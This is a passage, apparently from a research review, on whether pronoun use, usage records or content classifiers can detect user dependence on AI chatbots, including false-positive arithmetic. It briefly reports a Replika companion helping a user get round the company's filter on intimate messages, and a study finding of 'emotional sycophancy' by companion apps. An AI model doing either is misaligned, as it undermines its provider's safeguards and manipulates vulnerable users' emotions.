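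To tell these apart, a program would have to work out whom each "we" refers to. That requires interpreting the message and its context, as a content classifier does, and the main attraction of counting small words is that it avoids such interpretation.

"We" is also rare, as it was in the counselling chats. Suppose it makes up 0.5% of a user's words. A block of 500 words would then contain 2.5 uses on average, but if the words occur independently, chance would produce five or more in about one block in nine. A provider that treated a doubled count as a warning sign would often flag users who hadn't changed.

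In ChatGPT conversations, the correlation between pronoun counts and attachment anxiety was no longer significant after correction, and Chen and colleagues found no increase in similarity in the use of "we" over a conversation. But both studies looked at a general assistant, and "we" meaning a couple should be more common on companion apps.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. It followed the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users for a year before and after each user's first post in a Replika community, and compared the changes with those in similar people who discussed other chatbots, discussed voice assistants or did not post about AI assistants. The Replika users' language showed 10 to 13% more "interpersonal focus" than that of the comparison groups, but this category combines several kinds of words, and there is no separate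 figure for "we". The Replika users also expressed more loneliness, so it is hard to say whether the increase is good or bad.

The posts were also written to other people. Someone who joins a Replika community will naturally start to write about a relationship there, so part of the increase could come from the new topic. Messages to Replika itself might show a different pattern.

*We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) examined how Replika users write about their companions on Reddit. One user described working with their Replika to get round the company's filter on intimate messages, which is both a shared task and something a couple might do. Another said they had fallen in love and ended with "my heart is 100% in it now". The passage Rocha quotes from this second user contains "I", "my" and "him" but never "we", so a provider that relied on "we" to detect attachment would have missed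 them.

### How little "you" reveals

There is less evidence about "you", and studies of couples don't always count it separately. *A Pronoun Analysis of Couples' Support Transactions* (Hinnekens, Lemmens and colleagues, 2016) grouped it with "me" as a sign of separateness, in contrast to "we". That makes sense when a husband says "you never listen", but in a chat with an assistant, "you" is often just part of a request.

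Wang and colleagues quote one user who wrote "can you write this in prose:" and another who wrote "Can you please love me?" The word "you" makes up 17% of the words in the first message and 20% in the second. A program that counts how often users write "you" would treat the messages as almost the same, although only the second gives any reason for concern.

"You" can also refer to people in general or to the writer. If the widower writes "you get used to the quiet", he is talking about himself, but LIWC counts the word as second person. A week of such messages could look like growing attention to the chatbot when he is describing his life without his wife.

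The clearest result is still the growing similarity to GPT-4o in "you" words, which Chen and colleagues found in all ten repetitions of their analysis with different random partners. They say researchers would need direct measures of the relationship and of personality to tell whether this similarity reflects engagement or self-presentation. A provider could try to isolate engagement by deleting phrases such as "can you" and "could you" before counting. This would remove most ordinary requests, but also the "you" in "Can you please love me?"

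## Does anything in the chat logs track measured dependence?

No published study seems to have tested whether users who converge on a chatbot's style score higher on a dependence questionnaire. Researchers have measured convergence in WildChat, but they had no information about the users' state of mind. Wang and colleagues had both chat histories and a survey but compared word use only with attachment scores. The evidence that language style tracks dependence is therefore indirect. There is more direct evidence for usage records and content classifiers, which researchers have compared with users' self-reports.

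### The nearest tests of style

The closest study is probably *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women that compared language style matching (LSM) with changes in mental health. Of the 40 women compared, some talked with standard GPT-4 and others with a chatbot set up as a supportive listener. LSM was 0.71 standard deviations higher with the supportive listener. Across all 40 women, LSM correlated at −0.35 with the difference in their scores on an anxiety and depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval about −0.60 to −0.04).

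The sign of this correlation is hard to interpret, because women with higher LSM improved more if the researchers subtracted the earlier score from the later one, and less if they did the reverse. The women rated the supportive listener's responses as more empathetic, so kinder replies could have affected both the matching and the symptoms. Symptoms are also different from dependence, and a student might feel less anxious because she now messages the chatbot 20 times an evening.

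Chang and Wang, in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (2025), used LSM on a more varied group of chatbot users. Their data came from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They applied the LSM formula to 112 LIWC categories, not just function words, and tested whether each score rose as a conversation went on. They conclude that users and chatbots naturally converge, because the score rose in 58 of 98 categories.

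The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Chang and Wang counted a category as converging if its score rose faster than the average for all categories, and as diverging if it rose more slowly. Some categories will always fall on each side of that average, so the split between 58 and 40 does not show whether the speakers became more alike overall. It does suggest that scores for grammatical words, including pronouns and auxiliary verbs, rose more than scores for words about emotions or time. The conversations averaged only 3.4 exchanges, and nobody measured dependence.

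Chang and Wang found that users from countries with a high "power distance", where people tend to accept hierarchy without asking for a justification, matched the chatbot more closely on words of obligation such as "must" and "have to". The difference between the top and bottom quarters of countries was 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1. A provider that used a single threshold to flag high scores could therefore flag some nationalities more than others.

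Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied emotional mirroring, which is closer to what worries people about companion apps. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, they collected screenshots of companion chats posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used one model to turn the images into text and another to score each message for eight emotions, including joy, sadness and love. They kept the 17,822 conversations in which at least one of the user's emotions scored above 0.5 out of 1. The companions tracked and mimicked users' emotions and amplified the positive ones, even when users shared explicit or transgressive content. Chu and colleagues call this "emotional sycophancy" and argue that it could set off the same processes that create intimacy between people.

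This may well be how some attachments form, but it is the chatbot that mirrors the user. The screenshots are also short, with a median of six turns, and people presumably posted them because something unusual had happened. Chu and colleagues found that companion forums share members with communities that lean towards addiction-related behaviour and unhealthy ways of coping, but this overlap between forums doesn't show that the users whose companions mirror them most are the most dependent.

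An experiment suggests that users don't necessarily match a chatbot's emotional tone. In a 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, some of the 981 participants used a voice assistant with an engaging personality, and others used a neutral one that was more distant and professional. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the conversations and found that the engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but the people talking to it showed no matching increase.

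### Hours of use

The same trial offers the best evidence on usage. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned participants to text, an engaging voice or a neutral voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants had to use ChatGPT for 140 minutes in total. Most used it for about that long, but a small number used it for far longer. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten equal groups by total time, they found that emotional dependence and problematic use rose significantly over the study in the highest groups, and socialising with other people fell.

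Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the required minimum, so the heavy users were self-selected. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09), and people who used it more socialised less by the end (r = −0.22). Some of the apparent effect of heavy use could therefore reflect differences that already existed between heavy and light users. The larger correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variance.

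Hours of use are also a poor match for what people themselves mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own reports did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time and those meant to measure dependence. On average, the participants disagreed with the items on the dependence scales. A provider could predict a questionnaire score from hours of use and still miss what a user would describe as dependence.

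Besides total hours, usage records show whether someone returns to the chatbot at three in the morning, or deletes the app and reinstalls it two days later. These patterns resemble the loss of control in the definition of dependence more closely than total time does, but unfortunately the published analyses concentrate on duration.

### What emotion classifiers pick up

Phang and colleagues built 25 content classifiers, each a question put to a language model. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If the relevant broad classifier finds none, the program skips the 20 narrower ones, which saves a lot of computing. The narrower questions include whether the user is seeking support and whether the assistant has used a pet name such as "honey".

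The researchers ran the classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Most of the classifiers rarely or never triggered for most of these users. They triggered regularly for the most affected tenth, and for a few people they triggered in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use is concentrated in a small group even among heavy users, so an average over the whole platform would hide it.

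Phang and colleagues checked whether the classifiers agreed with survey answers from around 400 users. For four of the classifiers, the table gives the share of conversations that triggered each one, grouped by how users responded to the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend".

| Classifier | Strongly disagree | Neither | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's language is affectionate | 15.0% | 20.3% | 26.6% |
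| User seeks support | 10.8% | 16.6% | 21.4% |
| Assistant asks personal questions | 26.6% | 37.2% | 45.3% |
| Assistant uses a pet name | 0.8% | 2.7% | 11.2% |

The classifiers clearly detect a real difference, but the groups overlap a lot. People who firmly reject the idea that ChatGPT is a friend still use affectionate language in 15% of their conversations. The largest relative difference is in pet names, which the assistant uses, although the user may have asked for them. Considering ChatGPT a friend is also different from depending on it, and the widower would probably agree that it is a friend.

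The trial comes closest to testing content signals against measured dependence, because its participants had filled in a dependence questionnaire. Those who were lonelier at the start triggered the classifiers more often, but Phang and colleagues did not see a similar pattern for initial emotional dependence or initial problematic use.

This result is limited evidence because most participants scored near the bottom of the dependence scale, which leaves little variation for a classifier to track. Many were also talking about topics that the researchers had assigned. Still, the trial gives providers no support for using emotional content as a sign of dependence.

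Participants assigned personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, triggered the classifiers more often than the others. After adjusting for time spent, they ended the study with less emotional dependence and less problematic use than participants who chose their own topics, though the difference was no longer significant with longer use. A provider that treated emotional conversation as a warning sign would have flagged the group with less dependence.

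Conversation length can also distort the classifiers' results. Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as positive if any message in it triggered the classifier, and they acknowledge that this inflates the results for long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would flag about 10% of conversations with ten user messages and 39% of those with 50, even if none contained anything emotional. Phang and colleagues ran a further analysis to adjust for this, but a provider that skipped the adjustment would partly be measuring hours of use again.

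Phang and colleagues also came close to what an early warning would require. For each heavy user with at least 14 days of activity, they fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. Because the survey took place only once, nobody knows whether the people in that group were becoming dependent or responding to something else in their lives, such as a divorce.

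### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Emotional content may be a better signal on companion apps, where there is more of it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI in the US, 237 of whom donated chat histories totalling 464,687 messages. The researchers used one model to summarise each session and another to classify whether the summary described companionship. Human annotators agreed with the classifications 93% of the time.

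Companionship was much more common in the chat logs than in the survey. Only 11.8% of participants chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that the model classified as companionship. Part of this gap will come from people who underestimate how much they use the app for companionship or don't like to admit it. Some of the companionship in the logs is also fiction, since 68% of the donated sessions contained romantic or intimate role play. Zhang and colleagues accept that companionship in these sessions may be part of the story.

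Donors with a larger share of companionship sessions reported lower well-being (standardised coefficient −0.27, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09). The two survey-based measures of companionship were also negatively associated with well-being, at −0.48 for people's main reason for use and −0.32 for how they described the relationship. The share of companionship sessions is therefore one of the few chat-log signals that researchers have linked to how people's lives are going outside the chat.

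In the full sample, however, more intensive users reported higher well-being (0.27). The intensity scale combined time spent, the number of chatbots used, and statements about emotional connection and daily routine, so someone who enjoys using chatbots would score high. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the 28-day trial. Among the donors, intensity had no clear relationship with well-being.

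Companionship mattered most for the heaviest users when Zhang and colleagues used people's stated main reason for use, but neither of the other two measures showed a significant effect. Companionship also went with especially low well-being among people who were willing to confide in chatbots, but again only when the researchers used the stated reason. A provider therefore could not simply multiply hours by companionship and expect a better warning.

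The study also measured well-being rather than dependence, using six survey questions on life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. A lonely person who had just downloaded the app would score badly without depending on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) overstates the findings when it says that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they cannot rule out that unhappy people were more likely to look for company.

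### Fourteen signs of overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues tried to identify overreliance itself in the text. They used 44 earlier papers to list 14 behaviours, such as seeking comfort from the chatbot, letting it judge whether one's feelings are justified, and calling it uniquely able to meet one's needs. They listed 35 harms separately, so that relying on a chatbot would not count as harm by definition. Three to five people then read each of the 114 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI users that remained after the researchers removed 41 that were only role play.

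At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%), so at least 60 of the 72 showed no observable harm. The behaviours occurred in 9.8% of the users' messages, and five transcripts accounted for about 61% of those messages.

The figure of 63.2% mostly reflects mild behaviours, and the behaviours closest to the definition of dependence were among the rarest. The most common was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 transcripts and included asking a character about its life as a spy. Users shared their private lives in 35 transcripts and sought emotional support from the chatbot, which the researchers label emotional dependence, in 16. Five transcripts included claims that the chatbot was uniquely important, five (possibly some of the same ones) included statements about not needing to talk to anyone else,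 and one showed compulsive return.

Nguyen and colleagues next tested whether three openly available models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviours. They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly with the share of true cases found, up to a maximum of 1. They counted a detector as satisfactory if it scored at least 0.70 on the behaviour itself and at least 0.80 on average across messages with and without it. At least one detector met this standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours.

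| Behaviour | Transcripts | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 58 | 0.70 |
| Shares private life | 35 | 0.85 |
| Seeks emotional support from the chatbot | 16 | 0.78 |
| Lets the chatbot judge emotional matters | 13 | 0.93 |
| Claims the chatbot is uniquely important | 5 | 0.96 |
| Has no need to talk to others | 5 | 0 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 0 |

These scores are probably optimistic. The researchers tried several kinds of prompt with each model on the same messages and reported the best result for each behaviour. An F1 of 0.96 based on 16 messages from five transcripts could easily fall with new users. The test sets also contained one positive message for every four negative ones, a far higher share of positives than a provider would see in practice.

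No set-up found any cases of the last two behaviours in the table. The two had only six examples in total, so this could be chance, but compulsive return is also hard to recognise from a transcript. The human readers agreed less about it than about any other behaviour they could assess. Someone who opens the app 40 times a day may never mention it, but the usage records show it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest combining conversations with usage patterns and self-reports.

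They also compared the detectors with human readers, not with a questionnaire. A detector can match the readers' judgments perfectly even when the readers are wrong about the user. The links with harm have a similar weakness, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment". When a message counts both as seeking emotional support from the chatbot and as harmful dependency, the overlap comes partly from how the categories were defined.

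A better test should be possible with the same people, because the transcripts come from an earlier study in which the donors also answered questions about their attachment to the chatbot and the intensity of the relationship. Comparing those answers with the 14 behaviours would be a useful next step, though it would still not measure dependence itself.

Providers have started to publish their own figures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in roughly 0.15% of weekly users and in 0.03% of messages. With the 400 million weekly users that Phang and colleagues reported in early 2025, 0.15% would be about 600,000 people.

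The 0.15% and 63.2% figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things in different groups of people. OpenAI looked for heightened attachment among all users of a general assistant during one week. Nguyen and colleagues looked for any one of 14 behaviours in chats that companion app users chose to donate. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people are dependent.

### How style, usage and content compare

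| | Style | Content | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | No test against dependence | Tracks friendship and loneliness, but not initial dependence in the trial | Dependence rose among the heaviest users in the trial |
| Earliness | Possibly early, but needs a lot of text | Only after the user writes something revealing | Available from the first day |
| Evasion | Hard for users to control | Easy to avoid by not mentioning the relationship | Possible with a second account or a rival app |
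| Cost | Cheap counting, plus comparison replies | A model has to read the messages | Almost nothing |

Usage has the best evidence of tracking measured dependence, though the evidence for the other signals is weak. Its main limitation is that it can't distinguish the programmer from the student. Message content can, but it can't distinguish the student from someone who is having a bad month. Usage and content lead to different errors, which is a good reason to combine them.

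The only plausible advantage of style is that it might reveal dependence earlier, and the evidence for this is not encouraging. Blevins found no consistent rise in coordination within conversations, and the growth that Chen and colleagues found was small. A typical user has to write about 28 messages before the provider can score a single block of text, and by then the provider also has the content and timing of those messages.

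Ease of evasion matters less than it may seem. Users can hide their dependence from a content classifier by avoiding certain phrases, but most won't know the classifier exists. Someone who evades a usage measure by spending less time with the chatbot has arguably solved the problem. The main loophole is moving to a rival app, which defeats all three signals.

Content classifiers require a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues gave the model up to five messages before and after each message, and asked about each behaviour separately. With 14 behaviours and 11 messages at a time, the model processes up to 154 messages to assess one. The detector also can't respond immediately, because it has to wait for the later messages. A provider could reduce the computation by screening conversations first, as Phang and colleagues did, or by running the detectors only on users whose usage has changed.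 The second option would miss people who depend heavily on a few short conversations.

### A study that could settle the question

A first test may not require any new data. The 28-day trial produced 31,857 conversations from people who also completed a dependence questionnaire after the first week and at the end. About 327 of these participants were in the text groups, which is enough to detect a correlation of around 0.15 between user-side convergence and dependence. The researchers would have to remove the assigned prompts, which some participants may have pasted in. Four weeks at five minutes a day is also a short time to become dependent, so a null result would be only weak evidence that convergence and dependence are unrelated.

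A decisive study would follow people for at least six months and give them a monthly dependence questionnaire covering craving, sleep, friendships and failed attempts to cut down. It should recruit people who are new to a companion app, so that the baseline is measured before their habits form. A random sample of all chatbot users would not work because, at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a sample of 400 would contain, on average, fewer than one person with heightened attachment.

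The provider would need to keep participants on one version of the model throughout. Zhang and colleagues could not do this. Their chats covered more than two years, and as outsiders they could not tell when Character.AI had changed its system. The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gave participants special accounts with fixed settings, and similar accounts could keep the model the same for longer.

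It would also help to randomly assign half of the participants to a chatbot that often says "I" and half to one that rarely does. Users' own use of "I" would then shift in different directions in the two groups if they were adapting to the chatbot, but in the same direction if they were just warming up. This would separate two explanations that are confounded in ordinary logs.

The main analysis should predict each month's dependence from the previous month's dependence, hours of use and content classifiers, and then check whether adding user-side convergence improves the prediction. Using the previous score as a predictor is safer than analysing raw changes in dependence. Phang and colleagues found that high initial scores tended to fall on all four outcomes they measured, probably in part because extreme scores drift back towards the average. The researchers should also test whether dependence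 predicts later convergence, since people might start to sound like the chatbot only after they become dependent on it. They should test the final model on people whose data they did not use to build it.

Detecting a simple correlation of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 194 people. If 40% of the variation in the convergence score is noise, a true correlation of 0.2 will look like 0.15, and detecting it will take about 325 people. Testing what style adds to other predictors takes more. If earlier dependence, usage and content together explain half of the variation in later dependence, and style explains a further 1%, about 390 people would need to complete the study. If the dropout rate matched that of the 28-day trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,000 people, and over six months they would probably lose more.

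Researchers would also have to decide beforehand what to do when someone's score rises. Stepping in changes the outcome they are trying to predict, but watching a student get worse for six months to keep the data clean would be hard to justify. A reasonable compromise is to set a threshold for offering help, apply it to everyone, and analyse each person's data only up to the point when they reach it.

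## How many people would be flagged by mistake?

If dependence is rare, even a good test for it will mostly flag people who are not dependent. Three figures describe how well such a test works:

- Sensitivity is the share of dependent users whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of all other users whom the test does not flag.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged users who really are dependent.

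The PPV also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are dependent. If p is the base rate,

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose a provider has a million users, of whom 0.15% are dependent, and uses a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Such a test would be far more accurate than anything researchers have shown for writing style.

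| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 49,925 | 51,125 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 948,575 | 948,875 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2.3% of the flagged users are dependent, so the test flags about 42 users by mistake for every dependent user it finds. It classifies 95% of the million users correctly, but flagging nobody would be correct for about 99.85% of them. The specificity would have to be about 99.88% for half of the flags to be correct.

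### How common dependence is

The base rate is 0.15%, the share of weekly users who show signs of heightened attachment according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). That would be 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

False alarms may have inflated the estimate. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system detected 80% of the heavily attached users and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, a true rate of 0.06% would produce an estimate of 0.15%, and two thirds of the people counted would be false alarms.

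Anthropic made a more recent estimate from about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models during one week in December 2025. Severe attachment appeared in about one conversation in 1,200 and severe dependency in one in 2,500. Moderate levels of each appeared in roughly one in 450 to 500. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind these figures, defines severe dependency as being unable to function without the AI, and moderate dependency as having difficulty functioning and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. These rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because they count conversations instead of users, and a dependent student might have 50 conversations a week but reveal her dependence in only one.

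Surveys produce much higher figures. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. It also cites a study of 248 students in Zimbabwe, 33% of whom showed addictive patterns. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes a survey in which over 76% of regular users showed mild to moderate problematic use.

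Much of this variation probably comes from where researchers set the cut-off. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* found that 29% of 241 students were at mild risk, 8% at moderate risk and none at severe risk. The base rate in this sample could be 38%, 8% or zero, depending on whether the cut-off is set at mild, moderate or severe risk.

### What a pronoun marker would catch

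The best available figure for a pronoun-based marker is the correlation of 0.28 between use of "I" words and attachment anxiety. Treating this as a correlation with dependence probably overstates how well the marker would work, because attachment anxiety is a trait, not dependence itself.

For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.28 corresponds to a difference between their averages of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.58 standard deviations

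Suppose that both groups' scores are normally distributed and the provider sets the threshold to flag 5% of users who are not dependent. The threshold is then 1.64 standard deviations above the average for those users but only 1.06 above the average for dependent users, so about 14% of dependent users exceed it.

Among the million users, this marker flags 216 of the 1,500 who are dependent and wrongly flags 49,925 others, the same number as before. About 0.4% of flagged users are dependent, compared with 0.15% of users chosen at random. The result is only slightly better if dependent users are instead the top 0.15% on a continuous scale that correlates with the marker at 0.28. The marker then flags about 22% of them, and 0.7% of flagged users are dependent.

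A stricter threshold doesn't help much. If the provider accepts only one false alarm per 1,000 non-dependent users, the marker flags nine dependent users and about 1,000 others.

The table shows how the share of correct flags changes with the base rate. The 5% base rate for a companion app is an assumption, chosen because people who look for a companion are more likely to come to depend on one.

| Base rate | Good test | Pronoun marker |
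|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (OpenAI's estimate) | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 5% (assumed for a companion app) | 46% | 13% |
| 8.3% (Chinese students at moderate risk) | 59% | 21% |
| 24% (Chinese adolescents, second survey) | 84% | 48% |

A provider could easily make a detector look good by counting milder cases as dependence. As the last two rows show, more of the flags would then be correct, even though neither the test nor the users had changed.

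### Why detectors look better in tests

The same problem affects content classifiers, such as the overreliance detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested on data with one positive message for every four negative ones. One detector is designed to identify users who trust the chatbot's personal advice. Its best version, a majority vote of three models, had a precision (the PPV for messages) of 0.886 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.939.

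Suppose a detector has 90% precision and 90% recall on a test set of 100 positive and 400 negative messages. It finds 90 of the positives and wrongly flags ten negatives, or 2.5% of them. In the full set of transcripts, only 201 of 12,726 user messages (1.6%) were positive. At the same rates, the detector would find 181 of them and wrongly flag 313 others, so its precision would fall to 37%.

The 37% precision estimate may be too low, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. Half of its negative messages showed one of the other 13 behaviours, such as sharing private matters, which are easy to confuse with trusting advice. In the full set, only about 8% of negative messages did. If all the detector's mistakes came from these hard cases, it would wrongly flag 52 messages instead of 313, and its precision would be 78%. The true precision is probably between 37% and 78%,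 and it would be lower on a general assistant, where the behaviour is presumably rarer.

### Who is likely to be misread

People with depression are especially likely to be flagged by mistake because they tend to use more "I" words. They also greatly outnumber dependent users if dependence is as rare as OpenAI's estimate suggests. Suppose 5% of the million users are depressed and their rate of "I" words is 0.44 standard deviations above average, as in the comparison of patients with healthy people. The pronoun marker would flag about 5,700 of them, compared with 216 dependent users.

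Adding other word categories may not solve this. *Head versus heart* found 31 LIWC categories that correlated with loneliness, all weakly, and 27 of them also correlated with depression. Grief could produce similar language. If the widower writes about his wife's death every evening, his messages will express sadness and contain "I" words and private details whether or not he depends on the chatbot.

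A marker can also work for one racial group and not for another. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) found that use of "I" in Facebook posts predicted the severity of depression in White people but not in Black people (HCPLive). According to Penn Today, a language model for predicting depression was less than a third as predictive for Black users, and it still performed poorly when trained on Black users' posts. Rai suggests that the model may need more data, or that stigma may keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media.

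*Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* reports that the link between "I" words and depression seems equally strong in groups that differ in age, gender and clinical status. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding on race. If a marker is unrelated to dependence in some group, using it to flag members of that group is no better than choosing them at random. The provider would still flag some of them by mistake, and would miss almost all of the dependent users among them.

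The user's language also matters, since most ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that "I" words were not important for identifying depression, perhaps because depressed people often left out the subject of a sentence. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between the two in Korean, which also often omits pronouns. But all the Korean patients had already been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which may have weakened the link.

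These studies don't directly show what happens when people write in a second language, but the same habits could carry over. A Korean speaker who leaves out "I" in English might start to include it as her English improves, and a provider could mistake this for growing distress. If she learns phrases from the chatbot's replies, her style will also become more like the chatbot's for a reason unrelated to attachment.

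Autistic users could be flagged by mistake because of their habits rather than their grammar. Someone who finds routine calming might ask the same question at the same time every evening, which could look compulsive. Someone who finds typing easier than talking might tell the chatbot things they tell nobody else. Nguyen and colleagues warn against imposing assumptions about how people ought to seek support, especially on those with few alternatives. A provider should therefore measure its error rate among autistic users separately, because an average over all users would hide it.

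Pasted text can mislead a content classifier as well as a matching score. A novelist who asks for comments on a character's love letter may appear to be declaring love to the chatbot. Excluding messages of 20 words or more, as Wang and colleagues did, would remove many messages from companion chats, where user messages averaged 20.5 words in Nguyen and colleagues' data. The longer messages are probably also where people explain how they feel.

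### Role play and missed cases

Role play can cause false alarms and missed cases. Nguyen and colleagues removed pure role play by hand, which a provider could not do for millions of users. Even then, one of the 12 transcripts in which they found harm was mostly about an imaginary break-up with an ex-partner played by the chatbot.

But a provider that excluded all role play would miss people whose problem is the role play. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* lists escapist role play as one of its three types. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes a 50-year-old man who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on an idol he admired, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two caring sister figures, and he gradually improved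 over the next ten days.

Missed cases are easy to overlook because they are a small share of unflagged users. In the first example, only 0.03% of the unflagged users are dependent, but they make up a fifth of all dependent users. The pronoun marker would miss 1,284 of the 1,500 dependent users. A provider should therefore never tell users that a low score means their use is healthy.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that questionnaire scores don't always match people's own sense of dependence, so some missed cases would never be discovered. If a detector doesn't flag someone who feels dependent but scores low on the questionnaire, the provider will record this as a correct result.

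### Repeated flags and personal baselines

A provider should not act on a single flag, because the more someone writes, the more likely a classifier is to flag at least one message by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring combinations of behaviours rather than to isolated signals. Anthropic suggests studying sustained patterns in individual users, because its current safeguards mostly assess single exchanges.

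Requiring flags in several consecutive weeks greatly reduces the number of people flagged by mistake if each week's mistakes are independent. But many mistakes will recur, because whatever makes the widower look dependent this week will probably do so next week. The table applies the good test from the first example to the same million users. The last two columns assume that 1% of non-dependent users are flagged every week and that the other mistakes are independent from week to week.

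| Consecutive weeks flagged | Dependent users found | False alarms, independent mistakes | PPV | False alarms, some recurring mistakes | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 49,925 | 2.3% | 49,925 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 960 | 2,496 | 28% | 11,599 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 768 | 125 | 86% | 10,050 | 7.1% |

When the test makes the same mistakes every week, waiting for a third week makes the result slightly worse, because the test misses more dependent users and the number of remaining false alarms hardly falls.

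Comparing users with their own past removes some of these recurring mistakes, because someone who has always written "I" a lot would no longer stand out. Suppose 60% of the variation in weekly scores comes from stable differences between people, and the whole gap of 0.58 standard deviations appears when someone becomes dependent. With a long personal baseline, the pronoun marker would flag 23% of dependent users instead of 14%, at the same specificity. The share of flags that were correct would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

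Comparing users with their personal baselines can also lead to errors. Bereavement changes how people write, so a man who has just lost his wife would depart from his baseline and could be flagged by mistake. A user who was already dependent when the baseline began might never depart from it, and so would be missed.

A second test is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Who's in Charge?* used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations before a larger one rated the rest. This saves computing, but both models read the same text and could mistake the same fictional story for a real one. A questionnaire can add new information, such as whether the user has tried to cut down on chatbot use or lost touch with friends.

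### Matching the response to the flag

Whether a flag is reliable enough depends on what the provider does with it. A simple rule is that the total benefit of acting on correct flags should exceed the total harm of acting on false ones. For the good test at a base rate of 0.15%, the benefit to each correctly flagged user would have to be at least 42 times the harm to each user flagged by mistake. For the pronoun marker, it would have to be about 230 times the harm. For the good test on the companion app, where the base rate is 5%, 1.2 times would be enough.

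In aggregate research, false alarms do little direct harm to users because nobody contacts them, but they can still make the results unreliable. If the share of dependent users doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%, the share flagged by the good test would rise only from 5.11% to 5.22%. A fall in specificity from 95% to 94.9% would raise the flagged share by almost as much. Researchers would therefore need to keep checking the error rate on a sample of users with known questionnaire scores.

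An optional questionnaire is a reasonable response to a weak flag, because a user flagged by mistake can ignore it or lose a few minutes at most. The wording should be neutral, since "we think you may be dependent" would be wrong for about 98% of recipients. If the questionnaire also had 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, its errors were independent of the flag's, and every flagged user answered, 28% of those who tested positive on both would be dependent. That may justify offering them information about support, but not treating them as diagnosed.

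Reminders to take a break are also fairly harmless, but providers can send them without a dependence score. OpenAI already shows them during long sessions. If a reminder is mild enough to send to 42 wrongly flagged users for every dependent one, the provider could probably send it to everyone who has been chatting for a long time.

Changing how the chatbot replies is riskier. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a user keeps letting the chatbot judge emotional matters, it could ask what the user thinks before it gives an opinion. If a user seems to be replacing friends with the chatbot, it could encourage them to seek other support. These changes may help even when the flag is wrong, but the widower could find it hurtful if his companion kept urging him to spend time with other people. Responding to what he has just written would be safer than letting a hidden label change every conversation.

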